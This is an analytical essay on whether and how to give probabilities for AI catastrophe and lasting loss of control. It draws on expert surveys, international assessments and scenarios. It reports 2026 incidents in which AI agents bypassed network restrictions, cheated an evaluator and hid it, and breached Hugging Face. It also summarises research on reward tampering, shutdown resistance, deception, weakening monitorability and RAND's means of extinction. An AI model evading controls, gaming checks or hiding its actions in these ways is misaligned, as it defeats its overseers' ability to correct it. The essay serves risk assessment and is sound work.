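The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

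| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That ratio is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. In the rapid case, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

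An answer of 1% by 2030 does not contradict the Delphi panel's 21.5%, because a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people and the panel's threshold was one million deaths. Another question in the same survey, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, allows a closer comparison. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

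Part of that gap may arise because the Delphi study assumed no new safety measures and included harm to democracy and privacy. The averaging method also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and the institute's are medians. If five experts answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, their median would be 1%, but the 40% answer would raise their mean to 9.3%. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "what experts think".

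Earlier exercises found large differences between groups. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues mention only the 3% figure in the introduction to their Delphi study, but they note later that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

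A later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 160, whereas estimates of the chance that sea level will rise by more than a metre under very high emissions differ by a factor of about 25.

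Experts and superforecasters now largely agree on some related questions. Superforecasters gave the smaller harmful event a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the experts did, while the public gave it 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also found that both groups expect AI to outperform skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work by around 2050. But the institute's highlights give only the experts' figures for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so they do not show whether the two groups still disagree about that outcome.

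### International assessments without odds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the closest equivalent in AI safety to an IPCC report. World leaders requested the series at a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to this second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but governments did not approve the text line by line as they do for an IPCC summary.

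The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for this. They write that some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be as severe as human extinction. They call it a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is close to the IPCC's definition of a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, except that it doesn't describe the likelihood as low.

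Bengio and colleagues list the conditions for an AI catastrophe rather than giving odds. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, including by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use that ability harmfully, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them unintended goals. And people would have to deploy them with the access and permissions to do damage. Bengio and colleagues trace disagreement among experts to these same questions of capability, behaviour and deployment. The list resembles AR6's conditions for very high climate sensitivity and is probably the most useful part of their account.

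AR6 also rated each of its conditions as unlikely or very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues do not rate the likelihood of theirs, but they do assess the evidence on each one. In February 2026 they concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Some of that evidence was soon out of date. They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the testing organisation METR had measured a new Anthropic model, Mythos, succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours.

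In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a separate 40-member body to produce regular assessments. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also says the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. Like AR6's statement that the danger rises with warming, this gives the direction of change but no baseline level of risk.

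Like the IPCC, the panel is a standing scientific body that aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But it does not use the IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence, so readers cannot tell whether "may" means a chance of 1% or 40%, or how good the evidence is. It is also not entirely independent of the International AI Safety Report, because Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel.

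The panel does use expert guesses about the economy. It cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters on how much AI will add to productivity growth, alongside forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It could have reported the spread of estimates for catastrophe in the same way, without endorsing any of them. On biological weapons, it says only that AI is lowering the expertise needed and that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

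The report gives no odds, but on its United Nations page, Secretary-General António Guterres urges leaders to use the evidence to act "together, and without delay". Lawmakers may still want a probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which also declines to estimate the likelihood of the scenarios it covers, describes a US Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate that likelihood. AI companies mostly use verbal grades, such as "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.

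### Scenarios

The best-known narrative of AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which by early 2027 has AI that programs better than any human and uses it to speed up its own research. Later that year, staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can monitor it, and a small group ends up with enormous power.

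AI 2027 gives probability distributions for some of the steps in its scenario, such as the date when AI would surpass the best human programmers, but it gives no probability for either of its two endings. Its title is also easy to misunderstand. When the scenario was published, 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to surpass the best programmers, but the median estimates were later, and even the most likely year can have a fairly small chance of being right.

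*AI 2027* is much more specific than AR6's storylines. Its dates, companies and committee votes make the story easier to follow but less likely to come true exactly as written. The dates also let readers check the early chapters against real events, which they can't do with a scenario set in an unspecified future.

Public bodies write shorter and vaguer scenarios. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describe three paths for AI up to 2030. Progress could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They call all three plausible and do not rank them. The United Nations panel describes a single sequence, from today's early agents to networks of agents and, in the long term, to systems that improve themselves. Because the panel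 gives no alternative path or odds, the sequence reads like a forecast, although the panel's heading calls the trajectories "possible".

The slow and rapid cases in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey work like the IPCC's emissions scenarios, so calculating an overall figure requires knowing how likely each case is. A 2025 expert survey seemed to provide a weight of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. If the remaining 77% is assigned to slow progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%.

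The 23% was the share of the panel that experts predicted would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not the probability of that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

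### Should the numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such forecasts as an academic activity, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must give those people a justification that reasonable sceptics could accept. They consider three ways a forecaster could provide this justification and argue that each fails for AI.

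A forecaster could estimate the chance of AI catastrophe from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, just as insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but these are little help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology, not to the future systems that people worry about.

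A tested theory could replace past cases as a basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has observed an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable basis for AI estimates, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern AI.

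Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record is not enough to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates very small chances. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and their scores on that question are nearly the same. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

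This overstates the difficulty, because it mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Someone could test forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would be good evidence of exaggeration, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A harder problem is that a good record on rare wars or epidemics might not carry over to AI. Their conclusion therefore rests mainly on their argument about past cases, and their argument about track records depends on it.

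Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the top of their range. These reasons suggest a bias but do not show its size. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

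One common objection is that people can give probabilities to unique events, as Scott Alexander has argued. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that these particular estimates lack support, though they could in principle gain it.

Forecasters have also defended the practice as a way of holding people to account. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilistic forecasts show who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress, and that they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. This reply is convincing for progress in the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened.

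Decision theory offers a more fundamental reply. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a single probability for each event. On this view, even a government that ignores published estimates relies on one of its own. But the theorem requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, so someone who acts as if the chance of extinction were 50% can satisfy it as well as someone who acts as if it were one in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't provide the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, although it undermines the idea that a government can avoid relying on an estimate.

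Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, which is similar to robust decision making. But they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader's comment below their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This seems right, because advice that has to work only when the risk is negligible favors low estimates.

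Another reader there points out that it is hard to say what a world without AI safety work would look like, because making a system do what people want is part of making a product that sells. Climate scientists mostly avoid this problem, since they can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions and compare it with one where governments act. The same difficulty affects the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions of their two futures short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore a poor guide to what any particular law would achieve.

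Even forecasts that people can check need careful definitions. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the models were already on the market.

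## Whether AI catastrophe meets the rule, and whether a range can be given

AR6's rule applies to specific outcomes, but "AI catastrophe" covers too many to test at once. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that when people in the AI industry estimate the chance of "doom", some mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. The lasting loss of human control over advanced AI is a better test case, because the main international assessments already cover it.

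Definitions of loss of control differ. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon might meet that definition. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter one, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates those two cases and treats the impossible one as permanent, with results ranging from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Here, "lasting" loss of control means the permanent case.

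### Mechanism, harm and evidence

The proposed mechanism starts in training, because developers cannot fully predict what an AI model will learn, and it may learn a goal they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

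An unintended goal is more dangerous in a system that can protect it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the fear of a sudden takeover to two claims: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and power is useful for almost any goal, so it would tend to seek power. Its chances of success would depend partly on where people had deployed it, since an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

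People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. In Chin's gradual pathway, companies adopt AI because it is useful. AI then displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need and they lose their autonomy.

The scale of harm is the easiest part of the rule to establish. People who had permanently lost control of AI could not reliably correct any later harm. Such a loss would satisfy AR6's requirement of very large consequences, even though some forms of it might kill nobody.

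The best evidence against excluding the outcome is an incident from 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that it had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that such abilities appeared mostly in laboratories.

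People did stop the agents, and the panel acknowledges that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity basics. The incident is therefore evidence for the early steps of the mechanism, but it does not show that an AI could resist a determined effort to regain control. Still, stopping these agents is weak evidence that people could stop more capable ones, and the United Nations panel's preliminary report finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

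### The objection that nobody has shown an adequate mechanism

Chin concedes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically do not spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues tried to work out those steps for human extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They considered whether an AI could cause extinction, but not whether it would try.

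| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | Probably not | Too little ash and radiation to make the whole planet uninhabitable |
| Designed pathogens | Plausibly | A combination could be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
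| A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, if the AI evaded monitoring | Nowhere would remain habitable |

One difficulty in applying the rule to AI is that the field lacks physical laws for ruling out invented stories. These results help because they show that physics and biology can rule out some stories at the last step. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An assessment that required this kind of check would probably leave out extinction by nuclear weapons. It could not leave out extinction altogether, because Vermeer concludes that causing it would be very hard but not impossible.

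He adds that an AI would need to have human extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, and be able to win human help, hide its actions, and keep operating without people. These requirements are demanding, but he thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

A reply in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that causing human extinction would not be very difficult once people have lost control. Whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill the rest, as past genocides show, and an AI with lasting control would not need to hurry. This seems right about what could follow a lasting loss of control, but it assumes that such a loss will happen, which many sceptics doubt.

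Bengio and colleagues report two reasons for that doubt: AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argues, more mildly, that AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity but will eventually have to face the risk. These are reasons to give the outcome a low probability, but a sceptic who wants to exclude it would have to show that nobody can build the abilities or that monitoring will not fail. The 2026 incident makes it harder to rely on monitoring.

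Lasting loss of control therefore passes the test, but on weaker grounds than ice-sheet collapse. Nobody has watched an ice cliff collapse, or a society lose control of its AI, from beginning to end. Glaciologists can simulate the whole collapse and debate the equations, but nobody can do this for loss of control. Accounts of what the AI would do afterwards need to be checked one at a time, which is what Vermeer did.

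### "Low" or "not well known"

Calling AI catastrophe "low-likelihood" would take a side in a dispute about how likely it is. Published estimates of its probability range from well under 1% to about 20%, though they are for somewhat different outcomes. On the IPCC's scale, a chance of 0.4% is "exceptionally unlikely", 3% is "very unlikely" and 20% is only "unlikely".

All three are still some form of "unlikely", which is an argument for the label. But the IPCC normally reserves likelihood terms for findings it holds with high confidence, and nobody has that confidence about AI catastrophe. Vermeer also mentions people who consider extinction by AI nearly certain. In any case, a government that thought it had a one-in-five chance of permanently losing control of AI would hardly treat that chance as low.

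Saeri and colleagues report averages mostly above 10% from their Delphi panel, but describe them as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies. The averages therefore show that specialists have not agreed on a low chance of catastrophe, but they cannot show that the chance is high.

"Probability not well known" is a better description because it is accurate whichever estimate proves closest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes this position in its brief on the 2026 incident, which neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The IPCC failed to take this approach to West Antarctica in 1995. But on its own, "not well known" could mean one in a million or an even chance, so it should come with a range if experts can defend one.

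### From a box to an interval

Sea level can rise by any amount, so its probability box has to cover every possible amount. Lasting loss of control by a given date either happens or does not. Let X be 1 if it happens by 2100 and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it happens. The cumulative probability is then 1 − p at X = 0 and 100% at X = 1. Since experts can disagree only about p, the whole box shrinks to an interval:

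lowest defensible p ≤ P(X = 1) ≤ highest defensible p.

Three illustrative estimates of the chance that people lose control are 0.4%, 3% and 20%. These are close to figures that superforecasters, AI experts and a group of people concerned about AI gave in earlier exercises, though those exercises asked about extinction or existential catastrophe. The corresponding chances that people keep control are 99.6%, 97% and 80%, so the box at X = 0 runs from 80% to 99.6%. This is the same as an interval of 0.4% to 20% for losing control.

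This interval contains less information than the sea-level box, which had a central span that the IPCC could call "likely". An interval for a yes-or-no event has no such span. The interval here does not mean that the true chance is 66% or 90% likely to lie between 0.4% and 20%, and it gives no reason to prefer values near the middle.

It can still settle some decisions. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of losing control (r = 0.5) and the loss would be L = 1,000. Under the break-even rule, the measure is worth buying if p is greater than its cost divided by 500. The table shows the average saving minus the cost for a cheap measure and an expensive one.

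| Cost of measure | Threshold | Net result if p = 0.4% | If p = 3% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | +1 | +14 | +99 |
| 50 | 10% | −48 | −35 | +50 |

The measure costing 1 is worth taking at every estimate in the interval, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 50 can all support it. The measure costing 50 is worth taking only at the highest estimate. More generally, a measure that costs less than 2 is always worth taking, and one that costs more than 100 never is. For costs in between, the answer depends on which estimate is used.

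Two reasonable ways of deciding whether to buy the expensive measure give different answers. A planner who wanted to limit the largest regret would narrowly favour buying it, because buying it wrongly could waste 48 and refusing it wrongly could forgo 50. A planner who gave the three estimates equal weight would refuse it, because their average probability is 7.8%, below the 10% threshold.

Vermeer recommends AI-safety research and better pandemic surveillance, which would be useful even if AI never threatened extinction, and he opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. An interval like this one supports the research and surveillance if they are cheap enough. It supports his opposition to a shutdown only if the lost benefits would outweigh the reduction in risk even at the highest defensible probability, and he does not estimate those benefits.

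These results also depend on r and L. If the cheap measure cut the chance by a twentieth instead of a half, the interval would no longer be enough to decide whether to buy it. Using a single value for L also treats a disappointing future and extinction as equally bad.

### No agreed centre

AR6 could add a wide, low-confidence range for sea level because it already had a narrower range with medium confidence. AI catastrophe has no comparable medium-confidence range. The 3% estimate is the middle of the three, but it is not a central estimate in the IPCC's sense. If the example had included two more sceptical groups, the middle estimate would have been 0.4% or lower. No body of evidence supports 3% with medium confidence and 20% only with low confidence.

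The disagreement covers the ordinary course of AI development as well as the worst case. Brookings contrasts its own view with what it describes as an industry consensus that AI with general intelligence will arrive by 2030 or sooner. Climate science would be in a similar position if researchers disagreed about whether doubling carbon dioxide would noticeably warm the planet, and not only about how ice sheets would respond.

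Experts disagree mostly about the upper end of the range for sea level in 2100, but they disagree about the whole estimate for AI catastrophe. AR6's figure shows the main sea level projections as solid lines, with a dashed line above them. If a figure for AI catastrophe copied this design, any estimate drawn as a solid line would look like a scientific consensus that does not exist.

### Whether narrower quantities could have a first tier

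Some quantities related to loss of control are easier to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests making assessments more concrete by tracking precursor capabilities, such as the ability of AI systems to copy themselves or resist shutdown. It also recommends studying propensities, meaning how often and why systems use such capabilities.

The length of task that AI agents can complete is a good candidate for a medium-confidence range. The United Nations panel's preliminary report cites a finding that this length has doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks. If that trend continued from the three hours METR measured in May 2026, the length would be between about 10 and 24 hours after one year, which is narrow enough to plan with. After three years it would be between about 100 and 1,500 hours, so a first tier of this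 kind would be useful mainly for the near future.

Even the one-year range might not qualify for medium confidence under AR6's standards, because the panel attributes the doubling time to one study, much as the ice-cliff projections came from one model. To justify that confidence, more research groups would have to measure a wider range of work, much as the ice-sheet comparison projects compared models from several groups.

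Testers could also estimate how often agents evade their controls. If an agent completed 1,000 test runs with no evasions, testers could say with 95% confidence that its evasion rate in such runs was below about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one case about 95% of the time. At a million runs a day, a rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 3,000 cases daily. The estimate would apply to ordinary use only if the agent behaved the same way there as in tests, and leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests.

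Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they are hard to count. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. Reporting laws could help. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Turning reports into a rate would also require knowing how many agents are running and for how long. Otherwise, a rise in reports might only mean that companies were using more agents or reporting more carefully.

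These measurements would be worth publishing for their own sake, but they would not supply the missing centre for catastrophe. To see why, split the probability into two parts:

P(lasting loss) = P(serious escape) × P(no recovery, given an escape).

Suppose better measurements narrowed the chance of a serious escape to between 30% and 60%, while experts still put the chance of never recovering from one at 0.1% to 50%. The chance of lasting loss would be between 0.03% and 30%. Almost all of that range's width comes from the chance of never recovering, which no one can measure by counting smaller incidents. Bengio and colleagues likewise find too little evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to loss of control.

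An assessment could therefore give medium-confidence ranges for the narrower quantities once enough groups had measured them. It could also give a separate low-confidence interval for lasting loss of control, but it should not present that interval as the upper end of the ranges, because loss of control is a different quantity.

### Who decides which estimates count

Only the lowest and highest estimates affect an interval, so whoever decides which estimates are defensible has a lot of influence over it. The next table shows how adding estimates to the example or removing them changes the two measures.

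| Estimates included | Interval | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 3% and 20% | 0.4–20% | Pays | Unsettled |
| Without 3% | 0.4–20% | Pays | Unsettled |
| Without 0.4% | 3–20% | Pays | Unsettled |
| Without 20% | 0.4–3% | Pays | Does not pay |
| With 0.01% added | 0.01–20% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| With 95% added | 0.4–95% | Pays | Unsettled |

Leaving out the most concerned group leads to rejection of the expensive measure, and adding one very confident sceptic ends the unanimous support for the cheap one. Removing the 3% estimate changes neither result, even if most experts hold it.

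The AR6 sea-level chapter made this choice, and the reasons are on record. Two bodies could do the same for AI: the team behind the International AI Safety Report, since Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content, and the United Nations panel. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. They serve in a personal capacity, and their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

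The panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. This is sensible for a general report, but it is a poor way to choose the ends of an interval, because a group looking for agreement will be tempted to drop the highest and lowest estimates. The interval is meant to show how far apart those estimates are.

It would be better to set the conditions for including an estimate before anyone sees the numbers. All the estimates should refer to the same outcome by the same date, so an assessment could not simply combine figures from existing surveys. Each should also come with a written account of the steps behind it, so that others can check it against evidence such as the 2026 incident.

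The same conditions should apply to very low estimates. Someone who puts the chance of lasting loss of control at 0.01% has to explain why AI systems will almost certainly lack the necessary abilities, or why people would almost always regain control. People could still dispute some choices about whose estimates to include, so the assessors could publish the interval with and without each disputed group. A government considering an expensive measure could then see whose estimate its decision depended on.

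## Describing an AI catastrophe: storylines, consequences and warning signs

An interval shows how far apart the estimates for lasting loss of control are, but it does not explain how the loss might happen or what would follow. AR6 did this for ice sheets and ocean currents in a few sentences. A similar entry on AI, in an assessment that classed the outcome as a high impact potential event, might read:

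> As of December 2026, a lasting loss of human control over advanced AI cannot be ruled out this century. Its probability is not well known, and published estimates for related outcomes range from well under 1% to about 20%. It would require sufficiently capable AI systems with unintended aims, a failure to detect or correct those aims, and no means of recovery. Training already produces some unintended aims (high confidence). Current systems could not withstand a determined response (medium confidence), but future systems might be able to (low confidence). If control were lost, people could not reliably correct later harm, which could include the takeover of critical systems and, at worst, human extinction (low confidence). If safeguards do not change, the probability of such a loss increases as AI systems become more capable, act with less supervision and gain wider access (medium confidence).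 Early warning signs would include unauthorised actions by AI systems that spread further or take longer to stop than earlier ones.

The entry assumes only the four conditions necessary for a lasting loss of control. Unlike *AI 2027*, it has no plot or dated events, because each added detail would make the account less probable.

### Four conditions and the evidence for them

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the test. They then rated each property "highly" or "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the quality of the evidence,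 or "speculative" if the evidence was very poor or contradictory. They also worked out how stricter or more generous scoring would change the results.

| Property | Assessments | Strict scoring | Actual scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
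| Learning an unintended goal | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in its reward | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
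| Deceiving people strategically | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These labels describe the evidence, not probabilities, so they work like the IPCC's confidence ratings with a direction added. Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that there is some evidence for the property, but with serious limitations. The phrase is unfortunate, because many readers will probably take it to mean "improbable". None of the studies scored well on whether its results would hold outside the test. Researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

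The studies cover AI systems released up to mid-2025, and events in 2026 add much more evidence, first about capability. A lasting loss of control would require AI systems that could defeat people trying hard to regain it. The breach of Hugging Face showed that agents could break into another company's systems without anyone directing each step. AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body for advanced AI, described this trend in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A German blog post about the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), reports Anthropic's figure that AI models lead 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

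In August, however, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control. The two studies of self-copying that Uuk and colleagues reviewed reached opposite conclusions. Several independent bodies report that the relevant abilities are growing, which supports high confidence in that trend. Medium confidence seems right for the claim that today's systems fall short, because much of the evidence comes from systems that developers have since replaced.

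There is stronger evidence that AI systems can acquire aims their developers did not intend. In one experiment in the review, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". AISI also had an incident in which agents under test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

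Sceptics dispute what such incidents show. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, says the agent had cheated at a task someone gave it rather than gone rogue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that words like "rogue" draw attention away from how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison with 1970s ape-language research as a warning against seeing human-like strategy in behaviour that has a simpler explanation. They also point out that in one test of resistance to shutdown, the model could keep its goal only by taking harmful action.

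An agent that cheats has still done something its developers didn't want, even if these objections are right that it has no desires and that its managers set up the test badly. But the storyline depends on an aim that lasts beyond the task and gives the system a reason to resist correction. Experiments and incidents at different organisations support high confidence that training produces some unintended aims, but only low confidence that it will produce lasting ones, because the evidence for lasting aims comes mostly from artificial scenarios.

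The next condition is that people fail to detect or correct the problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

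Correction has worked better than detection. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, further restricted agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. The record is biased, though, because it contains only failures that somebody noticed. It supports medium confidence that people will detect some serious failures late, and low confidence that they would then be unable to correct them.

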